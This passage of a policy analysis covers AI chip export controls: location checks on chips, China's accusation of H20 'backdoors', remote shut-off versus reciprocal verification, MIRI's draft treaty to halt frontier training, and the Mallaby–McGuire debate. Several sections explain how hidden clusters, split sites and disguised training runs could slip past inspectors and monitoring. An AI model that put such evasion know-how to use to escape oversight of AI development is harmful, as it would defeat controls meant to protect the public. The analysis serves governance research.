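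Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could fill some of these gaps within about a year. They rate ten by effectiveness, and only three score "high", all of which check location. These include the timing check and physical inspection. Inspection takes a lot of staff time and needs safeguards against dummy hardware, such as tests that the servers work.

The third is to ask owners to return randomly chosen chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security would pick a serial number from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A smuggler would struggle to get a chip back from China in time. Honest owners should face little disruption, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45% a year needed replacing. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could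 recognise a fake, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

Their methods for checking how chips are used are weaker. Exporters could compare a customer's stated purpose with its normal business, but they rate this method "low" because a plausible cover story would pass. Auditors could also check how much computing power cloud companies give each customer, which they rate "medium" and which would help address remote access. Neither method would show what kind of model a customer was training, so a treaty to limit AI would need another way to establish that.

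Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a location system covering only registered chips could fail in the same way nuclear inspections did in Iraq. In the 1980s, international inspectors concentrated on facilities that Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, or hidden ways for an outsider to get in. The regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could "remotely shut down the technology", according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). It offered no technical evidence in public.

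Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that building them in would be a bad idea. Nobody seems to have shown that the chips have either. The H100's secret key could support a location check, but the key alone does not track the chip. The timing check does not require the ability to read the owner's data or switch the chip off.

Still, Beijing was reacting to real American proposals, though the regulator treated them as features that Nvidia had already installed. Nearly three months before the summons, Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location checks.

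Soon afterwards, American tactics gave China further reason for suspicion. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments. The devices were separate from the chips and meant to catch smugglers, so they don't support the claim about the H20, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder what else American authorities might hide.

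Chinese purchases of the H20 never recovered. In August 2025 Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April, before it needed a licence, and about $50 million in the quarter to October, after sales became legal again.

Fear of backdoors was probably not the main cause. Chinese officials were also reportedly offended when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. And they wanted customers for Huawei, so a security scare was convenient whether or not they believed it.

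Their later instruction to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference suggests they may have believed it in part. If Washington could switch off American chips, a country that used them for training would lose a training run, but one that used them for inference might lose banking or medical services. The instruction also protects Huawei's market, so it doesn't settle whether they believed it. Chinese companies seem less worried, given how much they were willing to pay for H200 servers on the unofficial market.

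### Reporting, shut-off and reciprocal checks

A location system could work in at least three ways, which differ in who gets the information and what they can do with it.

The first option is for chips to report their location to Washington, directly or through Nvidia. This is the most intrusive system the Chip Security Act seems likely to produce. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the 2025 draft avoided requiring kill switches and left tougher measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study. IAPS stresses that an owner would prove only a chip's rough location, without giving regulators access to anything on it.

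A restrainer could accept location checks if they replaced some of the controls. IAPS argues that tracking could reduce the need to ban exports to whole countries, since officials could allow sales to Malaysia, for example, with less worry about resale. But tracking could also just make the existing ban on China more effective. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the US government "cares about restricting China's chip access". If he is right, restrainers who want to end those restrictions would have little use for the checks.

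A remote shut-off would be much better at stopping smugglers than simple reporting, whose biggest gap is chips that never connect. With the kind of digital licence that Sastry and colleagues describe, Washington could renew a chip's licence only after a successful location check, so those chips would become useless. Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

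A remote shut-off would also give one government power over computers that other countries depend on. If more than half of the chips in permitted locations failed a strict timing test, an automatic shut-off could disable many lawful data centres. Even a system that made no mistakes would frighten Chinese leaders in a crisis, because they would have to assume that Washington might use it at the start of a war. They might refuse to buy the chips, or feel pressure to act before losing them. For advocates of restraint, this is probably the worst of the designs, since it would let the United States use its lead in chips to coerce other countries.

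Under reciprocal checks, the United States and China would each let the other verify where its chips are, including chips that are never exported. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version that could begin as soon as governments agreed to it. Each country would declare its data centres and keep a registry of chips. Foreign inspectors would check a random sample, and cameras would watch for chips leaving the data centres.

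In the high-tech version, each government could time the chips' replies to its own landmark servers, so neither would have to trust the other's clocks. But both would have to trust the chip's key, and anyone cheating might now be a well-funded intelligence agency instead of a smuggler. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough and that better ones would take at least two years. Both countries might also need to examine each other's chip designs and test finished chips for backdoors. A sealed security processor attached to existing chips could be quicker, taking one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install.

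The chips may not need perfect security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends making them tamper-evident, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. A determined government could still break a seal, but inspectors would find out and could demand an explanation.

Restrainers should find reciprocal checks the easiest to accept, because neither side gains control over the other's computers and China could see whether the United States was keeping its promises. The main objection is that the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. It has far more chips than China, so it would reveal more. A detailed map of its data centres could help China choose targets, if Triolo is right that governments might attack them. Checks through the chips could reduce that risk, because they can reveal a general area without an exact address.

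### Whether one-sided tracking would spoil a later treaty

The best argument for starting with one-sided tracking is that each further year of untracked sales leaves more chips for a treaty to find, as Shavit warned. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that adding security features to existing chips could take one to two years if governments were already tracking them. Engineers would also learn from experience with smugglers which methods fail.

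However, records held in Washington would help the United States verify China's promises much more than they would help China verify American ones. The records would cover exported American chips, but most of the chips China would worry about never leave the United States. Chinese negotiators would also be asked to trust keys issued by an American company that Washington had used for years to keep chips from China.

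One-sided tracking would probably damage trust in checks built into chips more than trust in inspections, because an inspector who counts servers and watches camera footage doesn't need to trust Nvidia's software. If Beijing came to see every American security feature as a weapon, a treaty could still rely on inspectors and tamper-evident seals. But they would need much more access to data centres, and both governments would find that harder to grant.

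Other countries' trust matters too, since the act would apply to chips exported anywhere. Chatham House argues that unpredictable American policy already gives allies reason to be careful about depending on AI systems they don't control. If tracking led some of them to buy Huawei chips instead, fewer of the world's chips would carry an American location check.

Washington could limit the damage by publishing the software for outsiders to examine and by letting someone other than Nvidia run the servers. CSET recommends a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which Beijing would not consider neutral. A firm legal ban on remote shut-off would probably do more to reassure foreign buyers. Foster's planned licensing bill would do the opposite, and if it followed soon after the Chip Security Act, Chinese officials could say they had been right about where tracking would lead.

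## A draft US–China agreement to halt superintelligence, and how chips would be counted

The most detailed plan for reciprocal checks comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. In November 2025, four of them published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the training of more capable AI, possibly for decades, but lets people keep using existing models.

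MIRI's researchers admit that neither government has the will to sign such a treaty. But the draft is useful for judging chip controls because it spells out what inspectors would have to know about the world's chips.

### What the two governments would sign

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used three times that to train V3, and OpenAI about twenty times that to train GPT-4. Developers could keep running such models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to improve one. A new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could do smaller runs freely.

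Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list their chips in a register and move the scattered ones into larger sites. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

A limit on computing power would not stay effective for long by itself, because improving algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for the same result. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it sevenfold. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training across distant sites, and faster AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

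MIRI's researchers estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. The draft agreement therefore keeps export controls but directs them at countries that don't join. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to everyone else, which makes access to chips a reward for joining, as in Belfield's proposal.

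Joining would end the American ban on selling AI chips to China, though perhaps not the ban on chipmaking machines. Members could transfer those machines only if the United States and China both agreed, so Washington could keep blocking sales of ASML's best machines to China, and Beijing could block new ones for American factories. The research restrictions also cover advances in making AI chips. Together, these terms could keep China's chip industry several years behind for as long as the treaty lasted, though MIRI doesn't put it this way. Beijing might well see that as a permanent version of the present controls.

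Restrainers would probably object more to the treaty's enforcement. If any country, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on its data centres. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its larger clusters and chipmaking machines. A strike by one nuclear power on another to enforce the treaty would be as dangerous as the attacks on data centres that Triolo fears.

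MIRI suggests much milder first steps, including a joint declaration by the two heads of state, a secure line between senior AI officials, confidential yearly reports on data centres, and advance notice of large training runs.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, perhaps the closest precedent. START led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Unlike the missiles, which governments owned, most AI chips belong to private companies that make money from them.

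### Counting chips from the factory onward

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments' ability to agree may depend on whether they can check on each other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such checks, dividing the work into tracking new chips, monitoring chips in declared data centres, and finding undeclared chips.

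New chips are the easiest to count. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025), one of the draft's lead authors, estimates that about three factories make all the logic dies for AI chips, though he calls this speculative. Inspectors at those factories, and at the few plants that make the memory and package the chips, could record each chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants and X-ray some of the vehicles that left.

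A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this system would work today, because a factory that can make frontier chips is too complex to build in secret.

The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing would not accept as a signatory. MIRI proposes copying the arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect the sites under an agreement that also involves the United States.

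Chips already sold are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller companies or unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

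An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI's survey of data centres has located about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once a data centre is on the register, inspectors would have to check that nobody there is training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. During training, the groups constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, but a finished model needs very little communication between groups to answer questions. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run.

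This needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see anyone's code. Its weakness is that developers are learning to train models with less communication between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

Inspectors could also look for signs of training in a data centre's power use and network traffic. Software has recognised AI training this way with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested whether a developer could evade detection. Another option is to rerun parts of a declared training run, as Shavit proposed. The two governments would then need a data centre where both trusted that the model would not leak.

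A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would be more convenient. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for debugging, and an owner could probably falsify them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with one would take another four years to become common.

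The same survey rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. The methods a treaty most needs tend to be the least developed.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Needs many staff and can't be continuous |
| Monitoring electricity use | Usable now for finding large loads | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Recognising training from power and network data | Usable now if the owner cooperates | Untested against deliberate disguise |
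| Register of chips | Near-term | Misses chips that nobody declares |
| Proof that a declared training run took place | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
| Meters inside chips | Needs research | Years from wide use |
| Training runs that start only with several governments' approval | Speculative | No prototype |

If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring is solvable, largely because of this fallback. But it would be expensive, and Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a shutdown would also end the economic benefits of running existing models.

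A bigger problem is that the draft treats existing models as safe to run. Its commentary says that, as of August 2025, these models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That claim is less convincing now that AI agents do some of OpenAI's research unaided.

Barnett, who also worked on the draft, explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If existing models can do dangerous research, inspectors would have to check what even very small clusters were running. Deleting the models would not solve the problem, because a government could not prove that it had kept no copies. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

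### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty would fail first at finding hidden chips, at some scale below 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre with 10,000 uses about 10 megawatts and needs a water-cooling plant that looks oddly large beside its fairly small building. A data centre with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

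In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Nobody had tried to hide these buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government did try, outsiders could not rule out a secret site with up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though such a site would be hard to conceal.

Electricity records help only a little in identifying AI data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines.

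Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would therefore matter a lot. The draft offers informants and their families asylum and cancels any contract that would silence them. This might work well, since a large secret project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, some of whom may be frightened of what they are building. But an engineer in China would probably risk more by talking than one in California, so the United States might learn less this way than China would.

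Informants would also help enforce the research ban. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and track. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including automated code reviews and sting operations. Even so, Scher called verifying research bans one of the plan's weak points. A few people can work on a new algorithm without a building that a satellite could find.

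The draft allows a "challenge inspection" when someone reports a suspicious site. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country must accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. However, the treaty's executive council must approve each one by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. As written, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this treaty article, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

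Under the draft's timetable, smaller clusters would take much longer to find. MIRI expects governments to locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding clusters near the 16-chip limit would take until the second year, long after the treaty's 120-day deadline.

### How many chips could go missing

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and a training run uses 40% of that. One chip does about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A group of 16, the largest that could legally go unmonitored, does about 2 × 10²³, so it would need five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. MIRI's researchers assume less precise but faster arithmetic and 50% use, so their estimate is two years.

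The same arithmetic shows how many hidden chips a cheat would need to finish a run within a year. The table compares that number with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world and the roughly two million in China at the end of 2025.

| Size of secret run | Chips needed for a year | Share of the world's chips | Share of China's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.0004% | 0.004% |
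| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 0.4% | 4% |

To rule out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the size of GPT-4's, inspectors could miss no more than one in 2,500 of the world's chips. To rule out a run at the draft's limit, they could miss no more than one in 250,000. On MIRI's faster assumptions, the number of chips they could miss would be 60% lower.

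Present records are nowhere near that good. Koopmanschap and Barten consider about a million chips unaccounted for, which is 125 times as many as a 10²⁶ run needs. One organisation with all of them in a single cluster could finish the run in three days. Barnett argues that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share, since a small share of a huge stock can still be enough to train a dangerous model.

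The task is easier than these figures suggest, for two reasons. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, and 80 chips in each of a hundred unconnected companies are much less worrying than 8,000 in one secret laboratory. Also, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP by today's methods would be weaker than many that people could still legally use, so someone who hid 80 chips could break the treaty without creating anything new or especially dangerous.

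The draft sets its limit that low partly to allow for better algorithms. Other proposals set higher limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two others would ban it above 10²⁷. Under a 10²⁷ limit, anyone cheating would need 80,000 chips, and a cluster that large is hard to hide.

Satellite searches could miss a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its 8,000 chips would use about 8 megawatts, just below the size at which those searches become reliable, and a government could also split the chips among ten smaller sites.

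Better algorithms would shrink these numbers every year. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 8,000 chips today would take about 900 in two years and 100 in four. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would cut the number to about 130 after one year. Counting chips would therefore work for long only if the research ban also worked, and inspectors would find that ban the hardest part of the treaty to check.

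### Whether a separate Chinese supply would spoil the count

Chips are easiest to count while a few factories make all of them. Critics of the American controls can argue that the controls push China to build factories that outsiders can't monitor. Supporters can reply that the controls limit the number of chips that outsiders can't count.

Some of the critics' arguments are already in the literature, including Sastry and colleagues' warning about a separate supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very lenient ones let smuggling continue. The paper also warns that a verification system built on a concentrated industry could fail if the industry becomes less concentrated.

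Neither paper estimates how many chips outsiders might miss, but published estimates of Huawei's output give a rough idea. Feith cites a forecast that Huawei will make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. If each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the high and low figures differ by about 245,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 30 secret runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The uncertainty about one company's output in one year is therefore far larger than a treaty could allow.

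Evasion of the controls has made this uncertainty worse. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the higher estimates of Huawei's output include chips it obtained from TSMC through other companies, which makes it hard to tell how many chips China can make by itself.

Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow. Critics could also blame the controls for the missing records, though Barnett doesn't. Smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, more than 80 times the number needed for a 10²⁶ run. If Nvidia had been free to sell those chips to China, it would know who had bought most of them.

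On the other side, Scher and Thiergart say export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. They add that an international agreement might not be needed, at least for a while, if the United States kept its lead through strong controls and very good security for its models. That now seems optimistic, with Chinese models only months behind. Al Ramiah and colleagues call export controls one of the few tools that can stop a dangerous amount of computing power from building up. MIRI advises governments to keep advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries while they prepare for a treaty.

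The claim that controls keep the uncounted stock small goes beyond these sources, but it follows from simple arithmetic. If outsiders miss 5% of the chips China makes, they would miss 15,000 H100-equivalents in a stock of 300,000 and 150,000 in a stock of three million. Limits on chipmaking machines are partly why Huawei's output is still small.

A separate Chinese chip supply would be impossible to count without a treaty. If China signed one, inspectors would watch SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's, and factories are much easier to find than hidden data centres. Inspectors would have more trouble counting chips that Huawei had made before inspections began, because the only full records would be Chinese. That problem would fade as the chips wore out, which usually takes a few years, but trust would be lowest in the treaty's first years.

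Beijing would have a bigger counting problem than Washington, which worries about missing Chinese chips. Five American companies own about 14 million H100-equivalents, so an error of 0.06% in their records could hide the 8,000 chips needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The chip controls don't address this problem. China would also have to rely heavily on sales records from Nvidia, a company that Washington regulates.

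On balance, the controls on chipmaking machines probably help verification for now, because they limit how many chips China can make that don't appear in foreign records. The case for the controls on chips is weaker. They keep some chips out of China, but they also make the chips that get in anyway harder to trace and give Huawei more customers. This judgement is inferred from the production and smuggling estimates, and better evidence could change it.

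### Evidence that would decide it

The most useful test would be to compare outsiders' estimates of one Chinese factory's output with the factory's own records. If they differed by only a few per cent, a separate Chinese chip supply would make inspectors' work harder but still manageable. If they differed by a factor of two or three, as current estimates of Huawei's output differ from one another, critics would be right that every extra year of Chinese production makes a treaty much harder to verify. China might agree to the test in return for a similar one at an American company, since neither country would have to accept a limit on its AI.

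Sales records for high-bandwidth memory offer an easier check. As long as Huawei depends on foreign suppliers for this memory, their records give a rough upper limit on how many AI chips it can make. Rhodium Group warns that slow American enforcement let China stockpile the memory, so the limit is already uncertain. The records will no longer provide a limit once Chinese companies can make enough of the memory themselves.

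Researchers could also estimate how much the controls have sped up China's chip industry by comparing the tools and materials that the United States restricts with those it still sells freely. If Chinese suppliers have gained ground equally fast in both, China's own plans are probably responsible. If they have gained much faster in the restricted products, it becomes more likely that the controls sped them up, as critics argue.

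For supporters, the main question is whether the controls make smuggled chips easier or harder to find. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export checks, such as location tests, would let governments try out methods that a later AI agreement could use. Critics would lose one of their best arguments if those checks recovered most of the smuggled chips, but if the chips stayed hidden, smugglers would have learned more from the enforcement than inspectors did.

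The answer also depends on when a treaty is signed. If Somala and Bye are right that Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030, the controls would keep China's stock of domestically made chips fairly small for a treaty signed this decade. A treaty signed in the late 2030s might have to deal with a mature Chinese chip industry, which the controls may have helped to create. Waiting is also risky because, as Barnett warns, governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and the more seriously they take the idea of a treaty, the more reason they have to start hiding chips.

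## Sebastian Mallaby's proposal to trade chip controls for AI cooperation

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in the New York Times in April 2026 that the chip controls had failed and that Washington should offer to scrap them if China helped keep dangerous AI away from rogue states and terrorists. He reasoned that China would need a reason to sign any AI agreement, and that lifting the controls could provide one. Both countries could go on building more powerful models under his proposal, so it is much more modest than the halt MIRI proposes.

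Mallaby had once supported the controls. In January 2023 he wrote in the Washington Post that they might keep China away from the frontier and give the United States a big lead. By 2026 he thought Chinese models were only about six months behind.

### What the bargain would cover

In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, Mallaby described two separate dangers: China might use AI against the United States, and criminals or terrorists might use it against anyone. During the Cold War, Washington relied mainly on deterrence against the Soviet Union but worked with it to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Mallaby wants Washington to do the same with AI. Other countries would get access to it if they accepted safety rules, much as countries without nuclear weapons got civilian nuclear technology in return for not building bombs.

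Mallaby's main worry is open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. When hackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models in a cyberattack in Mexico, the companies cut off the hackers' access, which they could not have done with an open model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Mallaby fears that a Chinese company will eventually release a similar model with open weights.

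Under his plan, the American and Chinese governments would review models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would ban powerful open-weight models. He thinks other countries would have to go along because none of them can produce advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

Mallaby was more cautious in the interview than in the essay. He said he would not give up the controls unilaterally, and that talks could begin while they were in force. He called loosening or removing them a "sweetener" that Washington should consider if it helped to get an agreement.

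The bargain would restrict third parties without slowing the United States or China. A review might delay a model's release, but the developer could keep training it and using it internally. Lifting the controls would let China buy more chips and speed up its AI development. The bargain would therefore appeal most to people who worry about terrorists, and much less to safety advocates who fear that a leading laboratory will lose control of its own AI. Restrainers should like it more than those advocates do, since it would end the controls and give the two governments something to work on together.

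One part of it would also be fairly easy to verify. If a Chinese company published a powerful open-weight model, everyone would know, whereas finding a secret training run would take the kind of inspections in MIRI's draft treaty. A government that quietly passed a closed model to an ally would be much harder to catch.

### McGuire's reply

Mallaby debated the controls with a colleague, Chris McGuire, who had handled technology policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, they agreed that the controls had loopholes, that powerful open-weight models were dangerous and that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI safety. They disagreed about whether the benefits of the controls outweighed their drawbacks.

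Mallaby said his doubts began with DeepSeek, which showed that a Chinese company could build very good AI after more than two years of controls. McGuire replied that DeepSeek hadn't surprised him, because in early 2025 a developer could still make a good model with relatively few chips. He argued that frontier models need more computing power every year, so the chip shortage should hurt China more over time. He estimated that Huawei would produce at most 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which matches Somala and Bye's figure.

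Mallaby also thought a lead of three to six months mattered less than how quickly a country adopted AI in its companies and armed forces. McGuire answered that faster adoption could not offset a lead of 18 to 24 months, but that is a lot to expect from the controls. If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier calculations, the United States would need about 40 times as much as China for an 18-month lead and about 140 times as much for a 24-month lead. At the end of 2025, the largest American owners had only about seven times as many installed chips as China. McGuire expects Nvidia's chips to pull further ahead of Huawei's, but Washington would also have to stop most chip smuggling and most Chinese rentals of chips abroad.

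He conceded that the rentals were a serious loophole. DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, he said, although Washington could at least cut off access to chips in American data centres.

Mallaby then questioned an assumption that he thought had won the controls support in Silicon Valley. A few years earlier, the head of a major AI laboratory had told him that it didn't matter if the controls leaked. They only had to slow China for three or four years, because by then AI would be improving itself and the race would be over. Mallaby considered this far too simple, since companies need time to fit AI into their work however fast it improves. McGuire said the Biden administration had never relied on that theory and had wanted as large a lead as possible because a larger lead was always better. This is a reasonable argument for wanting a larger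 lead, but it doesn't show that a slightly larger one is worth more than China's cooperation.

Mallaby's main objection was that the controls made an enemy of China when Washington needed its help to keep AI from dangerous groups. He argued that in 2022 Washington could have treated the spread of AI to such groups as the bigger threat, but it chose China instead. McGuire said officials had considered working with China but rejected the idea. They thought joint management of AI would be "profoundly more risky" than a large American lead. They also doubted that Beijing would negotiate in good faith, because Chinese officials regard arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

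Mallaby had just returned from an eight-day book tour of China, where he had about 30 conversations about AI. His publisher arranged the meetings, mostly with academics and technology companies. He was surprised that people kept raising safety unprompted. This undercuts the claim that nobody in China cares about AI safety, but it is weak evidence of what the government would sign. Mallaby's translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

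McGuire's best argument was that countries shouldn't need concessions to act on a shared interest. No government wants terrorists to have a model that helps them make biological weapons, so China ought to help prevent it whether or not it can buy Nvidia's chips. He gave the example of the locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming nuclear weapons. The United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on these while the two were rivals in almost everything else.

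Mallaby's answer, in the later interview, was that the two countries' interests only partly overlap. China might ban a model like Mythos at home but let its companies release an open version abroad, where it would mostly threaten Western networks. Giving up open models would also be a big change for Chinese laboratories. Beijing might therefore want something in return. Relief from the chip controls would be an obvious request, since Mallaby thinks China would struggle not to see them as "an act of aggression".

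On open models, McGuire wanted to start by holding China back, because Chinese companies make the best ones. Mallaby thought this was the wrong place to start, since an American ban on open models would achieve little while Chinese ones remained available. McGuire added that as algorithms improve, a dangerous model might eventually run on an ordinary computer. Chip controls would then help little, and an agreement not to publish such models would matter more.

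### The debate on the EA Forum

People who fear AI itself had been arguing about the same trade for months. Many of them use the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. After President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, *alesziegler's quick takes* asked why so many thoughtful people considered the decision bad for humanity.

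alesziegler argued that if superintelligence might be close, governments should pause AI development together. That requires the United States and China to trust each other, and chip controls damage that trust. The controls make sense only if one is confident that American superintelligence would turn out well and less confident about a Chinese one, and alesziegler saw no good grounds for that confidence.

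Washington imposed its chip controls without offering China an international framework for AI. In alesziegler's view, it should have made that offer first and imposed controls only if China refused. It should also have said that the refusal was the reason for the controls, just as Western governments explicitly tied sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine, so that Beijing would have known what it had to do to get them lifted.

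Someone who works on export control policy replied that the controls are leverage, which the United States should give up only as part of a deal, arguing that China will agree to a pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing. This person also thought that the controls had already done their diplomatic damage, and that repealing them would give up the advantage they provide without making Beijing forget them.

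alesziegler answered that leverage is useful for getting a pause only if somebody means to use it that way, and neither Biden nor Trump did. The United States already had plenty of leverage over China and was much shorter of trust. Repeal could restore some of that trust, even if not all of it. For comparison, alesziegler noted that share prices partly recovered when Trump partly reversed his 2025 tariffs, although investors knew that he might change his mind again.

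The events of 2025 give each side some support. China mostly retaliated against new restrictions, so keeping the 2022 controls would probably provoke little further retaliation, but extending them provokes more. Washington eased the controls without a deal when it issued the H200 licences, and it got nothing on AI safety in return, though it didn't ask for anything. The two governments did better when they exchanged concessions, in June and again in the autumn. Those deals mostly undid recent measures and had nothing to do with AI safety, so they are only modest evidence that a larger trade would work.

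Leverage also depends on how much Beijing wants the controls lifted. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted to talk about the controls. In 2026, however, Beijing let in very few H200s, so an offer to sell it more chips might no longer be worth much. Beijing would probably value chipmaking machines more, but Washington would be giving up much more by offering them, because the limits on those machines do the most to hold back Chinese chip production. Chatham House also doubts that the controls are the best source of leverage, and argues that they won't by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI.

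alesziegler had a second argument, for people who think superintelligence is a long way off. Governments usually reserve such severe trade restrictions for pariah states such as Russia. If China faces them anyway, it has less to lose by behaving like one, for example by starting a war. The export control specialist replied that countries routinely refuse to sell rivals technology with military uses, such as satellite components. alesziegler thought AI chips were more like steel or oil. Either way, the effect on the risk of war is probably small, because China would lose far more trade by invading Taiwan than it has lost through the chip controls.

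### Plans A to D

The two sides were also preparing for different futures, which they described using a scheme from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The scheme sorts responses to the danger from AI by how much political will there is to deal with it.

| Plan | What happens | What chip controls on China might do |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement slows AI development | Help by giving Washington leverage, or hurt by reducing trust |
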